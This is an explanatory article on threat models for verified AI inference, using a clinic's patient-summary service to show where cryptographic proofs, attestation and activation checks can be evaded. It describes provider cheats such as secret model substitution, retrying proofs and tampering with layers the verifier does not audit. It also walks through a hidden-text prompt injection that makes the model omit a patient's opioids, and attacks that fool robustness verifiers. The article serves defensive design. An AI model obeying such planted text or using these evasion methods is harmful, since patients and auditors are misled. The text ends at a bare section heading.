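# Threat models for verified AI generation: crafted inputs, tampered weights and activations, and forged verification records

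## What does a verified generation pipeline claim to prove?

A verified generation pipeline produces an AI output together with evidence, which someone else can check, about how the output was produced or whether it is correct. This evidence, called the verification record, may be a cryptographic proof, a statement signed by a processor, a log entry, a compressed sample of the model's internal values, or the verdict of a checking program. The prover, usually the company running the model, produces the record. The verifier, which may be a customer, an auditor or another program, checks it.

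The demand for verification records comes from hosting, where customers of a language model see only the text it returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the incentive this gives providers to bill for a large model but secretly run a smaller one, or a compressed copy of the large one. The swap cuts the provider's costs, and customers can rarely detect it from the text alone.

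A clinic might want a one-page summary of each patient's file before an appointment. It has no hardware for a large model, so it sends the file to a company that hosts an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The company returns a summary and a verification record. The doctor mostly wants to know whether the medication list is right, and whether the record helps with that depends on what kind of record it is.

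### From patient file to summary

The clinic's staff control the input by exporting typed notes, laboratory values and scanned letters from other hospitals. An outdated export or a doctored letter changes the summary even if every later stage runs correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, calls the protection available here "data integrity". A system can prove that data came unaltered from a named source, such as a hospital's server, but not that the source had the facts right.

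During prompt assembly, the provider's software places the file in a template, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer usually doesn't see) and splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint that proposes a proof system for commercial models, lists ways a provider could economize at this point: shortening the context, using a different template or reducing the budget for hidden reasoning.

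The weights are the numbers that training produced, often tens of billions of them. In model substitution, a provider runs a different model from the one it billed for. A subtle form uses quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, in formats such as INT8 (whole numbers) or FP8 (very short floating-point numbers). The rounding shifts the model's output probabilities slightly. Quantisation is ordinary engineering when the provider discloses it. Someone with write access to the servers could also edit a few weights to plant a particular behaviour.

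The forward pass is the computation that carries the tokens through the model's layers. Each unit multiplies the values of the units feeding into it by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) writes this as a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i). The result a_j is an activation, and the full list of activations is the execution trace. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it needs the attention mechanism's keys and values for all the tokens before it. Servers store these intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A provider can save money by skipping layers, keeping the cache at lower precision, or discarding its older entries. In the clinic's case, the discarded entries might cover the allergy on page two. An intruder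 with access to memory could overwrite activations or cache entries directly.

The forward pass ends in one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logits. A sampling rule uses them to pick the next token, and a temperature setting controls how often it passes over the top-scoring one. A pseudorandom generator supplies the randomness, so anyone who knows its starting value, the seed, can reproduce every draw. Sampling can also go wrong without an attacker. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that blocked the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

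Some pipelines then check the output, for instance with a program that confirms that every drug in the summary occurs in the file. The provider could skip the check, weaken it, or edit the text after it passes.

The provider then assembles the verification record. If the design omits something important, such as the system prompt or the number format, the provider can change it without invalidating the record. A dishonest provider might also try to forge a record or reuse a valid one from another request.

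Designers have less control over later use than over any other stage. The summary goes into the patient's chart, a colleague shortens it, and a referral letter quotes it. The verification record covers only the original text, so a reader who sees just a "verified" badge can't tell which version was checked.

### A correct computation and a correct summary

Verification records can support two different claims. The first, computation integrity, is that a stated model, run on a stated input, produced this output. Allen and colleagues write it as Output = Program(Input). The second is that the output has a particular property, regardless of what produced it. For example, the claim might be that every dose in a summary appears in the file it summarizes, that a mathematical proof is valid, or that a piece of code passes its tests.

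Suppose the file lists 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the published model, run exactly as specified, writes 50 mg. Computation integrity still holds. A verifier who repeats the run under the same conditions will get 50 mg again, and a valid proof will accompany a dangerous summary. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) makes the same point about estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's predictions. It explains that a protocol that verifies execution can pass an estimate built on skewed subsets of the data, because it checks the steps and not the statistical quality of the result.

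In the opposite case, the provider runs an 8-bit copy of the model but bills for the 16-bit one, and the summary is right in every detail. Cai and colleagues measured how often this would happen by comparing open models with quantised copies of themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3-70B answered 78.17% of questions correctly at full precision and 77.84% in FP8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the quantised copy scored higher, with 33.21% against 29.55%. If a provider had sold the quantised copy as the original, each correct answer would still have given the customer what they wanted, even though the claim about the model was false. The gap is sometimes larger. Llama-3-8B dropped from 20.43% to 15.24% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But classifiers that the same team trained to tell quantised from original text did no better than chance,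 so a customer can't rely on noticing the substitution.

Computation integrity guarantees nothing about the dose, but it is useful to a clinic mainly because it lets the clinic rely on past testing. If the clinic has tried the published model on 500 old files and found its error rate acceptable, that result applies to today's summary only if the same model, in the same configuration, wrote it.

A bare log entry establishes neither claim. Allen and colleagues list among the field's misconceptions that writing inferences to a blockchain (a shared ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite) makes them trustworthy. An entry stating that model X answered Z to query Y preserves what someone asserted, but it doesn't show that X ever ran or that X is any good.

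### Hashes, Merkle trees and nonces

A record has to refer to very large objects, such as a 140-gigabyte file of weights, without containing them, so it uses cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. A published hash of the weights therefore works as a commitment, because the provider can't later change even a single weight without changing the hash. For private weights, designers usually mix in a random value so that the commitment also hides the weights.

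A verifier that has only a single hash of a file needs the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one piece without the rest. The prover splits the data into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. To open one piece later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, about twenty hashes for a million pieces. Anchuri and colleagues commit to the whole execution trace of a response in this way. Their verifier then opens a few activations along random paths from the output back to the input and tests each one against the weighted-sum formula. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses a related idea, attaching commitments to hidden states and blocks of weights so that a few proofs can replace a full rerun.

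Replay is presenting an old record as evidence for a new event. To prevent it, the clinic generates a nonce, a random number used only once, for each request. The record must incorporate that nonce, so last week's record won't match today's request.

### The check, and the two ways it can go wrong

The basic check fits on one line:

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), record) → accept or reject

Here A is the architecture (the number of layers, their widths and how they connect), x is the input, y is the output, and Com(W) is the commitment to the weights W. The notation is adapted from *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), which uses it for zero-knowledge proofs. In that setting, the verifier accepts exactly when some weights W open the commitment and make A produce y from x. An output checker's claim, Check(x, y), differs in that it includes neither the architecture nor the weights.

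The meaning of the claim depends on how x, "produce" and Com(W) are defined. x can't be the patient file alone, because the model received the file inside a template with a system prompt. If x is the assembled prompt, the clinic has to see that prompt or rely on a commitment to it. A model that samples at random can produce many outputs from the same input, so Gong and colleagues assume a public, committed seed and arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, which together give one output per input. Com(W) identifies the model only if the clinic knows which weights were committed. With an open-weight model, an auditor can hash the developer's published file and compare the result with Com(W). With a closed model there is no published file, so acceptance ties the output only to whatever weights the provider chose to commit.

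A full statement for a commercial service therefore has more than five items. Song commits to the number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden instructions, sampling rule and stopping rule as well as the weights, and includes a session identifier and nonces from both sides in the public statement.

Soundness means that if A with the committed weights does not give y on x, Verify returns "accept" with probability at most some small, stated ε, however the prover behaves. Completeness means that if an honest prover ran the committed model on x and got y, Verify returns "accept", either always or with a stated probability close to 1. These two guarantees are also standard well beyond language models. For example, *EIFL* (2026), a protocol for checking the sums that a server computes when many parties train one model together, divides its security proof into soundness and completeness. Both figures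 are needed to judge a verifier, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

When a proof identifies weights only by their hash, showing that suitable weights exist proves almost nothing, because a hash is far shorter than the weights and in principle countless other files share it. A verifier needs knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes must actually hold the weights and a matching trace. Song asks for this property and adds that the claim concerns possession of a trace and does not establish which machine did the computing.

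Song sets ε at 2^-40, roughly one in a trillion, for a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts, and aims for an honest service to fail on at most about one response in a million (2^-20). These probabilities apply to a rather loose claim. The verifier checks random samples, and under the default settings a response counts as false only if at least half of the computational work or half of the generated tokens breaks the rules. When half is bad, each sample misses the fault with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^-105, which stays below one in a trillion even after 2^64 attempts. The guarantee does not cover a provider that corrupts 49% of the tokens. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

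The other difficulty is that an honest provider's hardware can give different results for the same computation. Computers round floating-point numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition on a graphics processor depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests share the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software with no random sampling, gave 80 different outputs. Requiring exact equality would mean rejecting honest providers, so the verifier allows a tolerance. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the verifier scores how far the provider's tokens depart from its own predictions, calibrates that score on runs it trusts, and flags a batch only if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold improves completeness but weakens soundness. Many zero-knowledge systems avoid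 the problem by generating proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, but Song objects that this version is not the one that served the customer.

### What each kind of evidence asks of the verifier

*VET Your Agent* (2025), a framework for checking the actions of AI agents, accepts any proof method that is complete and sound. Its main candidates are cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and re-execution by a group of machines. Activation fingerprints, output checkers and signatures belong on the same list. The choice often depends on what the verifier already has.

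A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The prover needs the weights and every intermediate value, but the verifier needs only the public items in the check (A, x, y and Com(W)) and the public parameters of the proof system. The method therefore suits providers who keep their weights secret. Proving is slow, however. Gong and colleagues cite a system that takes just under 15 minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights.

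Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. The processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. To check this statement, the clinic needs the vendor's public keys and the expected hashes of the serving software and the weights. It does not need the weights, and it can send the patient file encrypted into the protected area. Allen and colleagues report an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The clinic has to trust the chip's maker and whoever is responsible for the building's physical security.

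An activation fingerprint is a compressed extract of the model's activations that the provider sends with the text. The verifier runs the prompt and response through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint, so it needs the weights and the plaintext prompt, but not the seed. Karvonen and colleagues' version distinguished 4-bit quantised models from the originals almost perfectly using two output tokens. A match shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model chose the text, since a provider can write any response it likes and then compute the model's real activations on it.

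Re-execution with a shared seed closes that gap by checking whether the model, given the same random draws, would have picked the same tokens. The verifier needs more information than in any other method: the weights, plaintext prompt, sampling settings and seed. Verification is faster than generation because the verifier can process the finished response in one pass instead of token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of generation. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and about 300 tokens were enough to expose 4-bit quantisation. The clinic could download the weights of its open model, but it lacks the hardware to run it, so it would have to hire an auditor and show them the patient's file.

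An output checker tests the text directly. It needs the summary, the source file and a precise statement of the property, but not the weights, seed or vendor keys. A formal mathematical proof can be checked exactly, because a small program can confirm every step. "Supported by the file" is a much vaguer property. A program can match drug names and doses, but deciding whether the summary omits something important usually requires a person or another language model, whose judgment may be wrong.

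A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain private key signed exactly these bytes. To check it, the verifier needs the matching public key and a reason to believe it belongs to the claimed signer. Signatures take little computation and reveal any later edit to the summary, but they are weak evidence of computation integrity because, as Song points out, the party under suspicion is the one that signs the receipt. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a provider hides in generated text. Anchuri and colleagues note that they indicate that some AI model wrote the text, which the clinic already knew.

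## Who might attack the pipeline, and what can each attacker do?

If someone deliberately puts a wrong warfarin dose into the clinic's summary, the culprit could be a patient who doctored a letter, an engineer at the hosting company or a clerk who edited the chart a week later. A verification record that exposes one of these people may not expose the others. A threat model therefore specifies whom the system should stop, what they can see and change, and what everyone has to trust without checking.

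### How to describe an attacker

An attacker's position largely determines what they can change. Someone who writes a letter can change only words in the patient's file, while a server administrator may be able to overwrite weights, cached values or the finished summary. An intruder who can only read the server's memory can't alter a summary directly, but if the memory holds the key used to sign records, the intruder can copy it and sign anything afterwards.

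Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. The weights of the clinic's model are public, so the attacker's knowledge of the verifier matters more there.

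*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so an auditor short of time can check only the layers where errors would change the output most. On GPT-2, a small, older language model, the half of the layers chosen this way accounted for 64.7% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But a provider who knows which layers the auditor will check can tamper with the others. Wang therefore presents partial checking as a way to save effort for auditors who can keep their selection secret or accept some chance of missing tampering. The full guarantee requires checking every layer.

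*TensorCommitments* addresses the same problem with randomness. The verifier sometimes picks layers at random, and only after the provider has committed to the trace. A wrong trace then passes with probability at most 1 − p[1 − (1 − r)^k], plus a negligible term, where p is the probability that the verifier audits the altered layer, r is the share of wrong values in that layer, and k is the number of values the verifier samples from it. With p = 0.2, r = 0.1 and k = 20, the bound is about 82%. If the verifier always audits the same layers, p is zero for every other layer, and a provider who has read the verifier's code can alter those unaudited layers without being caught.

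A commitment protects data only from the moment someone makes it, so an attacker's options depend on timing. Weights that were already malicious when they were hashed will still match their hash. During the run, an attacker can change data after it arrives but before the pipeline measures it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to what a model did inside protected hardware. In this system, the host's untrusted software saves each request to disk before the protected area reads and hashes it. If the file changed before it was hashed, the clinic would notice only by comparing that hash with a hash of what it sent. After the output exists, an attacker can still edit the text or attach an old record to it.

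The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as its budget. A patient who submits a doctored letter probably gets one try, and the clinic may see it fail, whereas a provider can often practise in private. In proofs that need no live exchange, the prover derives the verifier's random challenges by hashing its own messages, so it can discard an unfavourable draft and start again before anyone sees it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for open-weight models, uses the standard bound that a cheating prover making Q hash queries succeeds with probability at most Qε, where ε is the error per query. Sable's ε is 2^-103, so even with 2^64 queries the probability is at most about 2^-39.

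Attackers can also work together. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks need control over both the training data and the data a model sees in use, because the attacker has to plant a trigger and later present it. A model supplier could plant the trigger, and the writer of a referral letter could present it. Song assumes that a provider may collude with its customers, who could send whatever requests the provider wants.

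### Saving money and causing harm

A provider who substitutes a cheaper model wants to cut costs on thousands of responses without being caught. Someone who wants to poison one patient may be willing to spend more than honest computation costs, so a method that stops the provider can easily miss this attacker.

The default thresholds in Song's FlashProve-Next suit the common money-saving cheats, most of which corrupt a large part of the computation. Detecting small changes to the text made after the provider has paid for the full computation is an explicit non-goal. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg could alter only one token in a 400-token summary, or 0.25%, far below the default threshold of half. If the verifier makes 105 random draws from those tokens, it misses the altered one about 77% of the time, and a provider who can retry needs to avoid detection only once.

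The two motives also differ in how many responses they involve. Under the 82% bound in the example above, a poisoner with a single target has good odds of passing the checks. If the draws are independent, a provider who cheats in the same way on 100 responses has at most about a four-in-a-billion chance of passing every check. Penalties therefore strongly deter a provider with a business to lose, but they do much less to deter someone who expects to disappear after one success.

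Some cheats save money but take special engineering. Song describes "prefix collapse", in which a provider sets the model's internal values for the prompt to zero beyond an early layer, so that the later layers remain consistent with each other. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt and filling the cache in an 80-layer model, while the checks would count only about 4% of the computation as bad. Song leaves it out of scope as exotic, since the trick exists only to satisfy the proof system. That seems reasonable for a provider using off-the-shelf shortcuts, but less convincing for a large one, which could pay for the engineering once and use it on every request. Nobody has measured how badly the trick damages the answers.

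### Which stages each attacker can reach

Patients, referring doctors and anyone else whose words end up in the file can change only the input. If the pipeline retrieves outside documents, the author of a web page or drug leaflet can change it too. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting attacks, which come from the person using the system, from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in content the system processes. These attackers have little power, but they don't need to defeat the verification record, because it stays valid whatever the file says. A user with an account can also send hundreds of variants of an input and see which ones pass the output checker.

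The model's supplier, meaning whoever trains or redistributes it, acts before the clinic sends anything. The supplier decides what the weights contain and often provides the tokenizer and prompt template. If it plants a hidden behaviour and publishes the hash of the resulting file, Com(W) will match. The supplier may also gain access to the server. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks stored models before a program loads them, warns that common Python file formats can run code while the model is loading.

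A dishonest provider can tamper with more of the pipeline than any other attacker, including prompt assembly, the weights, the forward pass, sampling, the output check and the record. It also reads the patient's file in plain text, and Wang points out that a proof of the computation doesn't prevent this. The provider shouldn't control what the clinic gets independently of it. For Solberg, this means a public registry with hashes of the weights and all other constants, the tokens the client produces from the text itself, and the client's nonce. A server that supplied its own hash of the constants could prove a different function from the advertised one.

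Solberg also considers a provider that refuses to answer. When the client's nonce determines the sampling seed, the provider can refuse requests until a seed gives an answer it likes, and every record it issues will still be valid. The clinic can defend itself by counting refusals for each prompt.

The provider that sells the summaries can itself be a victim if it rents its machines from a cloud company. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the disk, the other virtual machines and the software that creates the protected area, and who can read or change any network message. In the clinic's pipeline, this attacker can reach the stored weights, unprotected memory and the record on its way out. The provider's own employees may have less control over the hardware but more over templates and keys. An engineer who can use the signing key can produce records that outsiders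 cannot distinguish from genuine ones.

Someone with physical access to the machine can bypass its software. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention swapped graphics processors and devices inserted into the memory bus. A technician with such tools might reach the activations and cache inside the protected area, and might also reach the attestation if a hardware key leaks. Physical access helps less against a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't depend on any secret in the chip. If the technician corrupted values, an honest provider's proof would fail, but the technician could still steal patient data or stop the service.

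A colleague, a records vendor or an insurer may handle the summary later without having access to the model. They can edit the summary, remove its record, or attach the record to another patient's text. If the record relies on a secret key shared between the provider and the clinic, the clinic's staff can also forge a record. Dhekne notes that every legitimate holder of such a key can create valid evidence, so an outside investigator couldn't tell which side created it.

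People who receive records may also want the provider's secrets. Song requires the proof to hide the weights from anyone who holds it, because customers can forward proofs. Each of Sable's proofs, however, reveals a few pieces of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a closed model completely. This does not harm the clinic's provider, since its model is public. But the proofs also reveal parts of the execution trace, so Solberg warns against putting several clients' requests into one proof.

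### What six published systems assume

The table compares the threat models of six systems, with the adversary and the trusted parties as each work states them.

| System | Adversary | What the verifier has to trust | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, NanoZK | A provider that controls the servers and adapts to the checks | Standard cryptographic assumptions and a public commitment to the weights | Hiding the prompt from the provider, misleading inputs, poisoned training data, side channels, denial of service |
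| Song, FlashProve-Next | A provider that retries proofs and colludes with customers | Cryptographic assumptions and the published model commitment, but no hardware vendor | Small edits after full computation, false tool outputs, a model that cuts its own reasoning short, exotic cheats |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues, PAL\*M | Anyone who controls the host machine and the network | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and an authority that supplies reference values | Side channels, physical attacks, denial of service |
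| *TensorCommitments* | A provider that alters weights, activations or output, or swaps the model | The party that runs a one-time setup and publishes the model | Faults in places the verifier doesn't sample |
| Dhekne, Modelstamp | Someone who reaches the stored model files after the owner saved them | The original model, the checking software and any shared key | Backdoors already in the model, replay, forgery by a key holder, deleted files |
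| Solberg, Sable | The server that runs the model | The registry's hashes, the client's own tokens and the client's nonce | Hiding the weights and the trace from the verifier |

Dhekne and Wang both call their systems "verifiable", but the two systems protect different people. Modelstamp records a hash of the model file and the versions of the surrounding software, then checks both against that record before loading the model. If an intruder edits the weights and can't produce a matching record, the provider detects the change. The clinic gains no protection against the provider, who owns the original file, runs the checking software and decides what to load. In NanoZK, the provider is the adversary, and the clinic or its auditor checks the proof. A proof that passes shows that the committed weights produced the summary, even if everyone at the provider is dishonest.

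An attacker who corrupts the model before the first hash or commitment is made defeats both defenses. Dhekne trusts the model as its owner saved it, and Wang excludes poisoned training data from the threat model.

PAL\*M assumes the chips are trustworthy and does not address physical attacks. FlashProve-Next requires no trust in any vendor, but proving takes much more computation. A clinic worried mainly about a dishonest cloud administrator might be happy with PAL\*M, while one that fears a technician with time alone beside the machine has reason to prefer FlashProve-Next.

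*TensorCommitments* requires the verifier to trust whoever ran its setup, even though that party plays no part in answering the clinic's request. The setup creates secret values that nobody should keep, because anyone who did could open a commitment to false data.

None of the six lists the author of a doctored letter as an adversary. Song comes closest but puts the problem out of scope by not guaranteeing that results from outside tools are true.

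### The NIST and RAND taxonomies

Two existing taxonomies offer terms for describing attackers, though neither was designed with verification records in mind. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In their taxonomy, an attacker may aim to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong results or extract private information. For generative AI, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around a developer's restrictions.

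For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, they list six capabilities. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the data it receives in use, or may only be able to send it queries. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents some attackers from changing the labels on training examples.

Much of this applies in the clinic. A patient can change the deployed model's inputs, and a supplier can control its parameters. An insider who controls the source code also controls the random number generator, and so could influence which tokens the model samples. Vassilev and colleagues also classify an attacker who knows the defences as white-box, which includes a provider who has read the verifier's code.

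The taxonomy has no entry for a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, or for a forged or replayed record. It mostly treats the operator as the party under attack. It leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, although a verification record depends heavily on those platforms' keys, processors and logs. Its dimensions also leave out the attacker's budget and number of attempts, although a proof's soundness figure means little unless the number of attempts is known.

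RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pays more attention to attackers' resources in its study of how to protect model weights from theft. It sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", which it describes as thresholds along a continuum. The levels range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded nation-state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also lists 38 ways to attack and estimates which levels could carry out each one. These estimates are rough because they are rounded averages of expert opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

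The scale helps the clinic make a vague claim such as "secure against insiders" more specific. A bored administrator holds the same position in the pipeline as an intelligence service that has recruited that administrator, but the intelligence service has far more money, skill and patience.

However, RAND considers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not attacks that alter a model. It also excludes openly published models, because guarding one copy against theft is pointless when anyone can download another. The clinic's model is openly published, so nobody needs to steal it, but an intruder who edits the provider's copy could harm every patient whose file that copy processes. RAND also writes for AI companies defending themselves, so it doesn't treat the company as a possible attacker.

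RAND's feasibility estimates may also understate the risk of forgery. RAND assumes that the weights of leading models fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. But a signing key can be as short as 32 bytes, and a forger who can use it once on site doesn't need to take it out of the building.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers secrets closer to that size. It applies the same five attacker levels to technical ideas that someone could pass on in a short conversation or read off a screen, and lists 44 ways to obtain them. An auditor's secret list of layers to check could leak just as easily. But this report is also about unauthorised disclosure, so it covers how a provider might learn the list but not what the provider could then forge.

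## What can a crafted input do when the output is verified?

Suppose a patient wants a new opioid prescription and wants to hide his last three from the doctor. He brings the clinic a PDF of a letter from another hospital, to which he has added a line in white type on the white page. The line tells any software that summarizes the file to leave out earlier pain medication. Staff see an ordinary letter, but the export software extracts all the text, the provider places it in the prompt, and the model writes a summary that doesn't mention opioids.

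The verification record for this summary is genuine. The patient's line is part of the input x, and the provider ran the right model on exactly the file the clinic sent. A zero-knowledge proof, an attestation, an activation fingerprint and a full re-run would therefore all pass. A stronger proof system would also accept the provider's claim about what it ran, because that claim is true.

The record still helps an investigator, though it doesn't help the doctor who reads the summary that morning. It clears the provider of blame, and if the clinic keeps the file, the clinic can later use the record to show that the hidden line was in the input when the model ran.

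### Misleading the generator

Researchers first studied crafted inputs on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong while people notice nothing odd. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, write the usual attack as a search for a small change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

max L(θ, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

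Here θ is the weights, L measures how wrong the output is, and ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change. This size is the Euclidean length when p = 2 and the largest change to any single pixel when p = ∞. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes raise the error fastest. This is a problem for the clinic because the published weights that let an auditor check Com(W) also let an attacker test attacks on an exact copy of the model.

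Prompt injection, the method the patient used, takes less skill because the attacker writes the instruction in ordinary words. The template may mark where the system prompt ends and the patient's file begins, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the forward pass forces it to treat one part as instructions and the rest as data.

Allen and colleagues give a similar example from banking. A loan applicant submits a statement with hidden PDF text that inflates his assets, and a loan officer who looks at the page to confirm the model's decision sees nothing wrong. In their example, software that reads an image of the page also misses the hidden text, so a clinic could block this trick by working from page images or by comparing them with the embedded text. Neither measure would stop an instruction in visible type on page 40 of a long file.

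Defences inside the model have a poor record. Allen and colleagues list several families of defences that failed once attackers adapted to them, including methods that transform the input or hide the model's gradients. They consider adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, the most robust defence, but it takes a lot of computation and generalizes poorly. They also report that recent language models with safety training still fail against simple attacks that adapt to the model.

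Some designers assume that a model will sometimes obey the wrong instruction, so they limit what it can do. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tests such a gate on an agent, a model that can act on files. Before each action, a small program checks written conditions, such as whether the user owns the file the agent is about to delete. The gate blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden patterns. Koomullil inserted the unsafe actions directly, so these figures measure only the gate, not how often a model obeys injected text. Of the six misses, five stayed within the agent's declared budget and one passed because the rules lacked a clause. A gate like this could stop an injected instruction to order a drug, but not the patient's hidden line, because leaving opioids out of a summary isn't an action the gate can refuse.

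### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Another response to adversarial examples is to prove that small changes to an input can't affect the result. For a classifier f, a robustness certificate at input x with radius r establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ r

The condition means only that every input within distance r of the one the classifier received gets the same label, which need not be the right one.

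Randomized smoothing is one way to produce such certificates. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, has a neural network label them all, and returns the most common label. The more copies receive that label, the larger the certified radius, up to about 4σ. If too few do, the system abstains.

Ghiasi and colleagues found a way to get large certified radii for wrong labels. Their attack moves an image deep into the wrong class, where noisy copies of it receive the same wrong label. An ordinary adversarial example involves a smaller change and sits just across the boundary between two classes, where noisy copies receive different labels. The attack's changes are mainly smooth variations in brightness, which are less conspicuous than speckles or colour shifts. In one case, an unaltered photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, while the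 altered and mislabelled version had one of 0.24.

Both certificates can be valid at once. Their regions can't overlap, because an image inside both would need two different labels, so the two photographs must be at least 0.37 apart. The attacker made a change that is large by the certificate's measure but looks small to a person. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the certificates as technically correct but warn against treating them as evidence that a label is right.

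On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the attacked images had larger average radii than the natural ones at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The results were weaker on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Attacked images there averaged 0.38 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.61 for natural ones, though Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per image to save computing time. An unusually small radius might have exposed some of these attacks, but the radii of attacked and natural images overlapped too much for reliable detection.

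Distance is an even worse guide to meaning in text. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg adds a single character, and a summarizer that ignored the change would be dangerous. Koomullil tested how well distance tracks meaning in embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that retrieval software can find related passages. The certificate here covers a declared list of rewordings. If none of them moves the vector by more than R, and a document's vector has length 1, then none changes the text's similarity to that document by more than R. An attacker can choose a wording that is not on the list and moves the vector farther.

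The certificate is more useful if edits that change the meaning move the vector farther than edits that preserve it. Koomullil found that every meaning-changing edit did so for about 30% of 209 short questions with one embedding model and 20% with another. For 64 longer paragraphs, the figure was 98% to 100%. A clinic that retrieves pages with short search phrases would therefore be relying on the certificate where it is less useful.

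### Certificates that rounding makes false

Ghiasi and colleagues worked with certificates that were true but easy to misread. Other researchers found ways to make a verifier issue false ones.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) studies MIPVerify, a verifier that treats robustness as an optimization problem. MIPVerify looks for the image within distance ε of the original on which the correct class leads the others by the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, no allowed change can flip the label. This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network round their numbers.

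Rounding errors matter only where the margin is even smaller than they are. Jia and Rinard proved that such places exist for any continuous network that classifies some input robustly and doesn't give every input the same label. Between a robust input and a misclassified one, the smallest margin changes continuously from positive to negative, so for any given rounding error there is a point where this margin is positive but smaller than the error. Jia and Rinard found such images by dimming ordinary ones until the verifier only just accepted them. They then found nearby images that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled out any such images.

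The attacker in this experiment controls only the input. Software libraries round numbers differently, so an image that fools the network in one implementation may not fool it in another.

Later work gave the attacker control of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in 2021 in the solver that a verifier like MIPVerify depends on. Verifiers that carry upper and lower bounds from layer to layer, and round them outward, don't have that weakness. But Szász and colleagues showed that these verifiers prove facts about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. For instance, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't represent 2^24 + 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only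 on particular machines.

That attack requires supplying the clinic's network, which the model's supplier can do but a patient can't. But outsiders can also exploit the gap between the ideal network and the real one, as Jia and Rinard's images show. They argue that adjusting the verifier's settings won't close this gap. Either the verifier has to account for rounding in the software customers use, or the network has to use whole-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues also see promise in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

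### Winning a false pass from a judge

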